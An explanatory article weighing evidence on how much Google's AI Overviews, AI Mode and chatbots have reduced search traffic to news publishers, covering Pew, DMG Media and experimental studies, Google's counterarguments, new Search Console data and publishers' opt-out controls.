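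Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019, according to Chartbeat data reported by Search Engine Roundtable. The combined figure hid a decline in ordinary search traffic, which growth in Discover had offset. By then Discover sent these publishers more readers than ordinary search results did, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. Publishers in that position had kept their Google audience but had come to depend on what Google chose to recommend.

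The stability ended soon afterwards. In North America, search's share of pageviews fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 16% in the fourth and 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Once Discover was also shrinking, it could no longer make up for the decline in search.

Africa is the only region where search's share grew over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The gain looks more like a recovery than steady growth, because the share had fallen from 51% in early 2025 to 41%. Large publishers elsewhere had the smallest loss in Chartbeat's split by size, at 22%. None of the individual publishers that Semrush and Similarweb measured recorded a gain.

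## Are AI summaries the cause of the loss?

AI summaries have substantially reduced publishers' search traffic, but they probably don't account for the whole decline. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in early 2026, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. Most searches had no summary, so the loss across all searches was closer to 15% to 19%. Google Search referrals measured by Chartbeat fell by 40% in the year to July 2026, and the spread of AI Overviews explains perhaps a third of that fall.

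### Pew's count of clicks

The most widely quoted evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025. Pew studied 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of their visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

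Pew had a data-collection service rerun its panel's March searches between 7 and 17 April, and sorted them by whether a summary appeared then. It never saw the pages the panel had seen, so some searches in each group probably belonged in the other. Random errors of this kind tend to make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is.

The method may also have missed clicks. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the search page Pew collected in April, and many news results would have changed by then. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) recorded far more clicking, with 31.1% of Google queries on American desktop computers leading to a visit to an outside site. Pew's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the two groups than for judging how often people click.

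Even the comparison shows only a correlation, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. In Pew's data, summaries appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types "facebook" will almost certainly click, but a search for "what year did the Titanic sink" might not have led to a click even without a summary.

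Long before AI Overviews, Google answered many such questions with a featured snippet, a short extract from one page at the top of the results. *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, criticises Pew for not separating the effect of AI summaries from that of these older features. Some of the gap between 8% and 15% might have existed without AI summaries.

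### The Daily Mail's 89%

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a much larger figure. Its response to the regulator, *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, uses data from June and July 2025. On British desktop computers, the click-through rate was 25.23% when a Daily Mail page ranked in the top ten results and no AI Overview appeared. It was 2.79% when an AI Overview appeared and the page still had a visible link, a fall of 89%. The fall was 87% on British phones, 85% on American desktops and 87% on American phones.

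The often-quoted fall of "up to 89%" is the worst result from one publisher. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) reports that Authoritas, the search analytics company that supplied DMG Media's data, found a loss of almost 50% across British publishers.

The figure also covers only searches that bring up a summary. In July 2025, nearly 14% of the 5,000 British search terms that DMG Media was tracking did so. If every term had brought in the same number of readers, losing 89% of the clicks on 14% of them would have reduced the Daily Mail's search visits by about 12%. According to Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*, the newspaper's director of search, Carly Steven, told a conference that October that the fall in clicks had not been catastrophic for traffic, because many of the search terms that mattered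 to the Daily Mail had no summary.

The 89% may also overstate the effect of summaries. DMG Media told the CMA that many loyal readers reach its site by searching Google for "Daily Mail", alone or with a topic. Presumably, nearly all of them click. If the 25.23% includes their searches, it is a poor guide to how many people would have clicked on a result after searching an ordinary question without a summary.

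### Hiding the summary from half the users

An experiment can deal with this problem by leaving it to chance who sees a summary. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran one in January and February 2026. As Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, explain, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension assigned each person to one of three groups:

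- 396 people used Google as usual.
- 374 people had every AI Overview removed before they could see it, and the other results moved up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The two groups made 70,132 searches in total, and Google had an AI Overview ready for 43% of the first group's searches and 41% of the second's.

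On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it, so the summary removed 38% of the clicks. Searches ended without any outside click 72% of the time with the summary and 54% of the time without it. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search), as expected if the summary caused the difference.

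A June 2026 revision of the paper put the loss at 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked through spent about the same amount of time on the sites in both groups.

The experiment also weakens the main objection to Pew's comparison. When the summaries were hidden in early 2026, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61 clicks per search) as on the others (0.66). The difference may have been larger in March 2025, when Google summarised a smaller and more selective set of questions. But clicks in Pew's comparison were 47% lower with summaries, which is not far from the experimental result.

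The summary was at the very top of the page in more than 80% of cases, and there it cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Agarwal and Sen found no effect when it appeared further down. The first three ordinary results lost the most clicks. Google doesn't place summaries at random, so the searches with a lower summary may have been different in other ways, but the pattern suggests that publishers with top rankings would lose the most clicks.

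Across all searches, with or without a summary, people using Google as usual made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group without summaries. Part of this gap comes from the small difference, probably due to chance, on searches that had no summary. Over the fortnight, people using Google as usual made roughly 51 clicks each, about 15% fewer than the 60 in the group without summaries. This gap is smaller because the group without summaries made about five fewer searches per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

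If AI summaries also lead people to search more, total visits could rise even as click-through rates fall. *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown and colleagues, presents a model that allows for this. Agarwal and Sen found no reliable sign of extra searching over two weeks, although that is a short time for habits to change.

Their participants were paid volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, so the results may not hold for phones. The clicks went to all kinds of outside sites, including shops and Wikipedia, so news publishers may have lost more or less than the average. The researchers planned for about 1,500 people in their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, but ended up with 1,065. The main effect is still far too large to be due to sampling chance.

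The third group's results are more worrying for publishers but less reliable. People in AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per conversation, 44% fewer than people using Google without summaries. But many of them dropped out, and some installed another extension to avoid AI Mode, so those who remained were probably the people who liked it best.

Wang, Gleason and colleagues have since reached the same conclusion about referrals in their own experiment, reported in *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience* (2026), which Shi and colleagues cite.

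### Wikipedia, Reddit and the staggered launch

Google launched AI Overviews in different countries at different times, which gives researchers another way to look for an effect. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. American readers got AI Overviews in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that did not have them by default until after the study ended in December 2024.

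| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, compared with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, compared with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by nearly 16% after AI Overviews launched, but they also fell by about 11% in the editions whose readers mostly had no summaries. After allowing for that wider decline, the researchers estimate that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by 5.45% compared with the German edition and 4.82% compared with the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

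About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, they made about 13% fewer search visits. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Britain, India and four other countries also got AI Overviews in August 2024. Google also showed far fewer summaries in 2024 than in 2026.

The estimate assumes that English, German and French traffic would otherwise have moved together, and it leaves little room for error. It is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero if the languages drifted apart after the launch by more than about 40% of their largest drift before it. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites the same study for a fall of about 15%, apparently from an earlier draft. A threefold change between drafts is a reason to trust the direction of the result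 more than its size.

Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit benefited from AI Overviews. Google's rules keep sexually explicit communities out of the summaries but not out of ordinary results, so the researchers compared those communities with the rest of Reddit, using data on 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the communities that summaries could cite rose by 12.0% relative to the others, and the number of people commenting by 12.4%.

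The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. A summary can state a fact in full but can convey only part of a long argument, such as one about whether to move to Paris. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions, the advantage of the experience-based communities disappeared for the number of comments and fell by 59% for the number of commenters.

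The Reddit study measures comments, and a site can gain comments while losing silent readers. Anything else that favoured general-audience communities over explicit ones in late 2024 would have produced the same result. Still, the study is a reason not to apply one percentage to every site. Most news and reference articles are more like Wikipedia than a Reddit discussion.

Search data companies have made similar comparisons between search terms. Ahrefs' *New Research* compares click-through rates in December 2023 and December 2025 for 150,000 informational terms that had AI Overviews and 150,000 that didn't. It estimates the loss in click-through rate at 58%. Using informational terms in both groups removes much of the "facebook" problem, but Google still chose which questions to summarise.

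Semrush's data appear to show the opposite trend. For search terms with AI Overviews, the share of searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. People may have been getting used to the summaries and clicking more. Google may also have extended the summaries to searches where people already clicked more, which would lower the share even if habits had not changed.

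### From one search to a year's traffic

The total loss of clicks depends on both the loss per search and the share of searches that have summaries. Suppose that 15% of searches led to a click before there were summaries. Summaries then reach 43% of searches, Similarweb's figure for July 2026, and only 8% of those lead to a click, while the rate for other searches stays at 15%. Out of every 100 searches, the 57 without a summary would produce 8.6 clicks and the 43 with one would produce 3.4. The total would be 12 clicks instead of 15, a fall of 20%.

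A 40% fall would reduce clicks from 15 to 9 per 100 searches. Adding a summary to a search reduces clicks by an average of 0.07, so summaries would have to appear on about 86 of every 100 searches to account for the loss of 6 clicks.

This calculation assumes that the summary causes the whole gap between 15% and 8%, that people search as much as before, and that summaries appear as often for publishers' subjects as for others. It also ignores clicks on links inside the summary. Including these clicks, at 1% of searches, reduces the total loss to 17%, and a 40% fall would then require a summary on every search.

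The most unrealistic assumption is that no searches had summaries at the start. Chartbeat measured the 40% fall from July 2025, when Similarweb already found summaries on about 15% of searches, so only the increase from 15% to 43% can explain a loss during that year. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates of the damage per search.

| Source of the estimate | Clicks lost when a summary appears | Total loss, from no summaries to 43% | Total loss, from 15% to 43% | Searches that would need a summary for a 40% fall from none |
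|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | 39.8% | 17% | 12% | More than all |
| Pew Research Center | 47% | 20% | 14% | 86% |
| Ahrefs | 58% | 25% | 18% | 69% |
| DMG Media | 89% | 38% | 29% | 45% |

Even at DMG Media's rate, the spread of AI Overviews is not enough to produce a 40% fall in one year. At the experimental rate, it accounts for 12 percentage points of the fall.

Publishers could have lost more than these totals if their subjects attract more summaries than average, as explainers and health articles do. These calculations also exclude AI Mode, which grew quickly over the same year and would add to the loss. If a tenth of searches had moved from ordinary results pages to AI Mode, and each lost 44% of its clicks, publishers would have lost roughly another 4%. Together, these two effects could explain much of the gap, but the available data don't show how often summaries appeared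 on the searches that used to bring readers to publishers.

### The other suspects

A page's search visits depend on how often Google shows it and how often people then click. AI summaries mainly reduce how often people click, whereas most of the other proposed causes reduce how often the page is shown. Publishers can see both figures in Google's Search Console.

The PPA, a British association of magazine publishers, cites a lifestyle article on how to get rid of an insect. The article's click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% over a year, although it stayed on the first page of results and Google showed it about as often as before. A lower ranking can't explain a drop of that size. But the PPA chose the example to support its case, and new advertisements or videos above the link could have contributed.

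Changes to Google's ranking can ruin a single site, but they matter less across publishing as a whole because one site usually moves down when another moves up. A ranking change would reduce traffic at hundreds of publishers together only if it favoured something other than publishers, such as forums, shops or Google's own YouTube. A change that favoured well-known names would also fit Chartbeat's finding that small publishers lost far more search traffic than large ones.

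Some losses began before the summaries existed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but AI Overviews were available only in the last of those three years. Any decline in the first two years had another cause, perhaps a problem specific to the site or a change in how Google ranked it.

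Chatbots are another possible cause, since people who use them may search less overall. Shi and colleagues followed the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT searched more for a few weeks and then less, and after five to seven months they were making about 39% fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. But even at its peak, ChatGPT reached just under 8% of active households a month. If all of these households had searched as much as everyone else and then cut back by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%.

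People choose when to start using a chatbot, which makes cause and effect hard to separate here too. Users did not choose the timing in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households already using ChatGPT anonymously showed no detectable drop in searches afterwards, although the lighter searchers among them searched 36% less. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 2019 to 2024, found that people who adopted chatbots searched more for a short time and went on to visit a wider range of websites.

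These studies end by July 2025, just as the 40% fall begins, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since. In November 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. If all those searches would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have lost about 17% of its potential searches, although some of that loss would predate July 2025. ChatGPT sends little traffic to publishers, since only 5.4% of its sessions in Shi and colleagues' data led to a visit to an outside site. Chatbots could therefore explain several percentage points of the latest fall, and more than they could have a year earlier.

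The news cycle can hide the effect of summaries as well as exaggerate it. American search referrals kept rising for several months after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, as a presidential election approached, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute wrote that it was "not clear how much" of the later decline was due to AI Overviews, and that Google had largely kept them off hard news. The news cycle is a weak explanation for the loss in the year to July 2026, because that period ended with the World Cup.

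Falling interest in news and the move to social video would reduce direct visits to news sites as well as search traffic, because people who tire of the news or follow it on TikTok also stop opening newspapers' home pages. But across Chartbeat's network, pageviews from Google Search fell much faster in 2025 than total pageviews, which suggests that search itself had changed. The two trends may still have reduced search traffic by a few per cent, and by more at some sites.

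### The French claim

In their dispute with Google, French publishers have claimed that they lost a third of their traffic. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France only on 22 July 2026, so whether AI summaries could have caused the loss depends on when it occurred.

If the loss came before the launch, summaries shown in France can't have caused it. Some readers in countries such as Belgium and Canada could have seen summaries earlier. But even if a quarter of a French newspaper's search visitors lived abroad and summaries reduced their visits by 20%, the newspaper would have lost only 5% of its search traffic.

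If the loss came afterwards, Google would have had to introduce summaries very quickly. At Pew's click rates, summaries would have to appear on about 71% of searches to cut search traffic by a third. At the experimental rate, they would have to appear on 84%. In Germany, where Google had offered AI Overviews for much longer, Sistrix found them on just over half of its search terms in November 2026.

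It also matters whether the publishers mean a third of their search traffic or of all their traffic. In the European regions that Chartbeat measures, search supplied 19% to 33% of pageviews in the third quarter of 2025, so a typical site could have lost every visitor from Google without losing a third of its readers.

French publishers' records from before 22 July could still be useful to both sides. For two years, France had the same chatbots and social video as its neighbours, but no AI Overviews. Any fall in its publishers' search traffic during that time, after allowing for readers abroad, would show how much the other causes can reduce traffic without AI Overviews.

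## How does Google answer the publishers?

Google says that Search still sends websites about as many visitors as it used to, that these visitors are more interested in what they find, and that publishers who lose traffic are losing it to other sites. The first claim was plausible when Google made it in August 2025, but total traffic could hold steady while news sites lost a large part of their visits. The only public experiment found no support for the second claim. Google hasn't released the figures needed to check the third.

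### Google's case

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, has made Google's argument most fully. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that their average quality had risen. She argued that AI Overviews lead people to ask more and longer questions, and that the page shows more links than before, so websites have more chances to attract a click. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may stop at the answer, she wrote, but for many other questions people read the summary and then click to learn more. She added that readers are turning to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, so some sites gain visits that others lose.

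Almost a year later, on 17 July 2026, Nick Fox wrote that AI features alone were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026). A spokesperson repeated the figure to the Journal a few days later. According to 凤凰网科技, the spokesperson added that the AI features display links prominently and that Google gives site owners clear controls over their content. Google was still testing its new opt-out control at the time, though. Fox has also told the BBC, "From our point of view, the web is thriving," as Abu-Fadel reports.

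Google's most recent statement dates from 1 December 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes the weekly figure again, along with a new one: half of the sites that appear in the AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

Google's one real advantage in this argument is that it can count clicks from its results pages to every site, whereas each publisher sees only its own visitors and researchers have to work with samples.

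### Billions of clicks, gained and lost

Google has said that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day and that the AI features send billions a week. If "billions" can mean anything from 2 billion to 9 billion, the AI features could supply anywhere from 3% of weekly clicks from Search (2 billion out of 63 billion) to 64% (9 billion out of 14 billion). One person who replied to Fox's post called the weekly figure "a vanity metric without a denominator", according to PPC Land (2026). Another asked how Google planned to share revenue with the sites whose information it uses.

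The weekly figure also leaves out the clicks that the summaries prevent. In *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), Courtney Radsch, a critic of Google who directs a media research centre at the Open Markets Institute, reports updated results from Agarwal and Sen's experiment. In these results, 100 searches led to 62 clicks on outside sites when the extension hid the summary and 37 when people saw it. Links inside the summary supplied about 7% of those 37 clicks, or fewer than three. The other links on the page therefore lost about 28 clicks, roughly ten for each click on a summary link. At that rate, Google could truthfully report billions of clicks from its AI features while sending outside sites fewer clicks in total.

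### How a steady total can hide a large loss

Reid's statement about the total covers the year to August 2025, when Similarweb found summaries on about 15% of searches. At the experiment's rates, that many summaries would remove about 6% of all clicks, and a similar increase in searching would replace them. By July 2026 summaries appeared on 43% of searches, and searching would have had to grow by another 14% in a year to replace the additional lost clicks. Neither Fox's figure nor the December one is compared with an earlier year.

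Total clicks could still have held steady, though. In the invented example below, Google goes from showing no summaries to showing them on 43% of searches, and each summary removes 0.25 clicks. People search 21% more, just enough to keep the total level. News sites start with 5% of clicks, their share of the links in Pew's study, and lose 40% of their visits, as Chartbeat's publishers did in the year to July 2026.

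| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100,000 | 121,000 | +21% |
| Clicks per search | 0.62 | 0.51 | −17% |
| Clicks to all sites | 62,000 | 62,000 | None |
| Clicks to news sites | 3,100 | 1,860 | −40% |
| Clicks to other sites | 58,900 | 60,140 | +2% |

News sites receive such a small part of the traffic that a 40% loss for them would lower the total by only 2%, which most people would still call "relatively stable". A 2% gain for all other sites would roughly offset even that drop. Reid and the publishers can therefore both be right, and a figure for the whole web can't settle a dispute about news sites.

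The example depends on growth in searching. Google credits its AI features with some of that growth, but Agarwal (2026) told a seminar in July that the experiment found no sign of this. Searching could also have grown for other reasons, which would raise Google's total just as much.

Longer questions probably don't help publishers either. If people move from short searches to long ones, which bring up summaries far more often, fewer of their searches will end in a click. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected, in reply to Reid, that Google doesn't disclose how many of the additional searches lead to a click.

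### Better clicks

Reid defines a quality click as one after which the person doesn't quickly return to the search results. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, said in July 2025 that visitors from results pages with AI Overviews were likely to stay longer. Reid gave a possible reason in an April 2026 interview with Bloomberg, saying that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

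If she is right, bounces should be rarer among the clicks that remain. Suppose 30 of every 100 clicks are bounces, and summaries remove 40 clicks, including 25 bounces. Then 5 of the remaining 60 clicks would be bounces, and the bounce rate would fall from 30% to about 8%. If summaries removed bounces and other clicks in equal proportion, the rate would stay at 30%.

Agarwal and Sen looked for such a difference by measuring how often people pressed the back button, how many visits lasted less than ten seconds and how long people spent on the page. According to PPC Land, none of these measures differed meaningfully between people who saw the summaries and people who didn't. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that people were also about equally likely to return to their search. The lost visits seem to have been much like the ones that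 remained.

The experiment could have missed a small improvement. These measures also don't cover purchases, and Reid has argued that people who click after reading a summary are more likely to buy something. Click quality across the whole of Search could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better ranking. Google has published no data on any of this. Losing bounces would also hurt a publisher, because a reader who leaves after ten seconds has usually seen an advertisement.

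### Visits that move to other sites

Some sites, including Reddit, have probably gained from the changes Reid describes. However, Reid named no sites that had gained visits and gave no figures for forums, video or news.

A shift between sites can't explain the experiment's result. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all outside sites, so a visit that moved from a newspaper to a forum would have left their total unchanged, but the total fell sharply. People did not click more on advertisements or Google's own pages either, so most of the missing visits did not take place. However, the experiment compared two groups over the same fortnight, so it can't show whether readers' tastes have moved away from news sites over several years. That part of Reid's argument could be true in addition to the effect of the summaries.

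Fox's remark that the web is thriving is harder to test, because he didn't say what he was measuring. One outside indicator is how many chances websites have to show ads. Index Exchange, an online advertising marketplace, found that these fell in 2025 for 69% of the publishers it works with. PPC Land reports an average decline of 14%. AI summaries may not be the cause, but the decline is a bad sign for sites that depend on advertising.

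### Google's criticism of outside studies

Reid said reports of dramatic traffic declines were often based on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples, or traffic changes that occurred prior to" the launch of AI features. Fox had already made the point about timing on a podcast in May 2025, and when Pew's study appeared that July, Google called its methods flawed.

Each of Google's criticisms applies to some of the evidence, such as Pew's rerun searches, the Daily Mail's 89% figure and Business Insider's early losses. They were reasonable in August 2025, when nobody had published an experiment.

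Later work has addressed much of this criticism. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) apparently uses the same browsing data as Pew's study, but adds a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and for the features of a search that make a summary more likely. It still found a link between summaries and fewer clicks. The model can account only for features the researchers recorded, but Agarwal and Sen avoided that problem by using random assignment. According to Radsch, they also switched the groups partway through, and the effect reversed.

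Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* uses click counts from Google's own Search Console, so Google can't easily dispute them. It could still object to how Ahrefs compared search terms.

Some outside data appears to favour Google. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click-through rate on searches without a summary rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. Its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) treats these searches as an opportunity for websites. But the rise may come from a change in which searches lack a summary. If Google adds summaries to the searches on which people click least, the average for the rest goes up even if nobody clicks more.

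### Whether people prefer direct answers

Finally, Google argues that it gives people what they want. Reid wrote in 2025 that Google's data showed people were happier with the new search. In a November 2026 interview that Schwartz transcribed, she said that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". She said that nobody needs a whole web page to learn the time in Japan, but someone who used to spend an hour a week reading fashion blogs still wants to hear from other people. She saw less interest in "very shallow surface level reporting" and plenty in expertise and deep research.

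Her distinction is sensible, and publishers would have trouble defending a page that exists only to give the time in Tokyo. But the experiment's participants didn't report the benefit Google describes. Those who saw AI Overviews rated the quality of their searches, and how easily they found information, no higher than those who didn't. Many people dropped out of the AI Mode group, but this is weaker evidence against Google because they hadn't chosen AI Mode and got it for every search.

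### The data Google has released

Until June 2026, site owners couldn't separate their sites' appearances in Google's AI features from their other search results. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that counted impressions, the number of times the features showed a link to a site. Google first offered them to some British site owners and said it would add more measures over time. Six months later, it added clicks and click-through rates.

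The first checks gave mixed results. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers ten sites whose links appeared 165 million times in AI features and received about 250,000 clicks, a combined click-through rate of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions, and without it the combined rate would be about 0.7%. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that, across ten sites, the combined rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search.

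Google's claim about half of all sites can also be true, because it counts every site once, however large. But a site can belong to that half and still have lost most of its clicks. Suppose that 4% of a site's appearances in Search used to end in a click, that summaries cut this to 1%, and that its links inside the summaries get 1.5%. The site would belong to that half because 1.5% is higher than 1%. Schwartz's own site belongs there too, with a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall, a figure he calls "really bad".

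Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, compared two periods and found that AI features were showing links to every site he checked more often, but click-through rates had fallen on most of them. The AI features in Search still brought the typical site a noticeable minority of its clicks, he writes in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026). *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that estimate from a site that had withdrawn its pages from the features. The site's ordinary links may have gained some clicks after it left.

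The new figures still have limits. Google groups searches by topic instead of listing them, saying that many are unique and could compromise people's privacy. It doesn't explain in its help pages whether the AI figures include clicks on Top Stories, a row of news headlines that sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. If those clicks are included, some of the higher rates may come from ordinary headlines. Publishers also have to export the figures by hand, since Google hasn't made them available to outside software.

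Above all, the reports can't show how many readers a site would have had without the summaries. Google could find out by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did, and could publish the change in clicks to news sites. A spokesperson told the *Columbia Journalism Review* (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*) that the company runs tens of thousands of experiments on live traffic each year. It has very probably run such a test already.

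### More links, labels and previews

In 2026 Google also changed its AI summaries to encourage more clicks. The Next Web (2026) describes five changes from May, including previews of forum discussions and more direct links to product reviews. Google also began placing links beside the passages they support and labeling links to publications that a reader pays for. In early tests, people were "significantly more likely" to click on a link with this label, according to eWeek's *Google Unveils 5 New AI Search Features*, but Google gave no figure. In June, Hutchinson's *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (2026) reported that Google had also added website previews.

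Google has given figures only for Preferred Sources, a setting that lets readers choose publications whose links then carry a badge. Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May. It said the badge roughly doubled click-through rates and that readers had chosen more than 345,000 different sources, according to PPC Land.

Doubling the click rate adds few clicks if the rate is low to begin with. In Pew's study, people clicked links inside summaries on 1% of visits, while the click rate for ordinary results was seven percentage points lower when a summary appeared. Even if every summary link carried a badge and drew twice as many clicks, publishers would regain one of those seven points. The badge appears only for readers who have already picked a favourite, so it does not help unknown publishers.

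Google has also tried rewriting headlines, which it says helps people find relevant pages. In one experiment, its software replaced The Verge's headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". In Discover, where AI-written headlines are now standard, Google put "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite. Editors who had spent years writing headlines to suit Google were unhappy. A co-founder of *WTF Is SEO?*, a newsletter for people who do this work in newsrooms, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that publishers increasingly regard Google as "not a partner but a competitor".

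Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment before the May changes, so links inside the summaries may now attract more than 7% of clicks. But any gain has been too small to reverse the decline in publishers' traffic. According to Chartbeat, search's share of North American pageviews was still slipping in the third quarter.

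## Can a site leave the AI summaries and stay in Google Search?

Yes, since 31 August 2026 any website has been able to withdraw its pages from Google's AI summaries while keeping them in the ordinary results. Google built this opt-out under pressure from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA. It covers only the site's own pages, so Google can still place a summary drawn from other sites above the publisher's links. A publisher that opts out on its own may therefore end up with slightly fewer visitors than before.

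### One crawler, two uses

Googlebot gathers pages for both the ordinary results and the AI summaries, so a site that blocks it in robots.txt loses its place in both. Google used to defend this design by telling site owners that AI was "built into Search and integral to how Search functions", so the rules they set for Googlebot were the way to control access. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out to the regulator that Microsoft and OpenAI run separate crawlers, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

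Google-Extended was not designed to keep a site out of the AI summaries in Search. It is a name that a site can list in robots.txt, and Google still fetches the pages with its existing crawlers. The setting keeps the pages out of Gemini's training and stops Google from using them to ground answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, its service for software developers. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's warning that the setting does not manage how a site's content appears in Search.

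Publishers could also put instructions in a page's code. The noindex instruction removes the page from Google's results, nosnippet removes the text under its link, and max-snippet limits that text to a set number of characters. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* describes these instructions, and its *Search generative AI control* describes the new switch.

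| Control | Ordinary results | AI summaries | Training of Google's AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Google can't read the pages, so they largely disappear | Google can't read the pages, so it can't draw on them | Googlebot collects nothing new |
| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect; Google can still use and link to the pages | Keeps the pages out of future training |
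| noindex | The page disappears | The page disappears | None stated |
| nosnippet | The link stays, but without text or a video preview | Google can't use the page's text as direct input | None stated |
| max-snippet | Shortens the text under the link | Limits how much text Google can use as direct input | None stated |
| Opt-out control | No effect on ranking | The site's links and text disappear | No effect |

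Before the opt-out control existed, nosnippet came closest to what publishers wanted. The newspaper with the article on egg prices could have used it to keep its text out of the summary and its link in the results. But the link would have appeared with only a headline, while rivals' links had preview text, and some readers would presumably have chosen a rival. A publisher could reduce this problem by blocking only certain passages, such as the paragraph that explains why prices rose, but someone then had to choose the passages.

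The instructions in a page also work only if Googlebot can read them. If a site blocks Googlebot and adds noindex, Google never sees the noindex. The max-snippet limit doesn't apply where a publisher has licensed its content to Google or has supplied it as structured data, a labelled format that search engines can read easily.

To stay out of both the summaries and the training, a publisher now needs the new switch and Google-Extended. Even then, Google may use the publisher's pages for general purposes, such as helping its systems interpret the language of queries and web pages.

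### The British order

A law passed in 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. On 28 January 2026, the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) proposed a first set of rules for publishers' content. The CMA was concerned that publishers had too little choice over Google's use of their pages in AI, too little information about that use, and too little credit for it.

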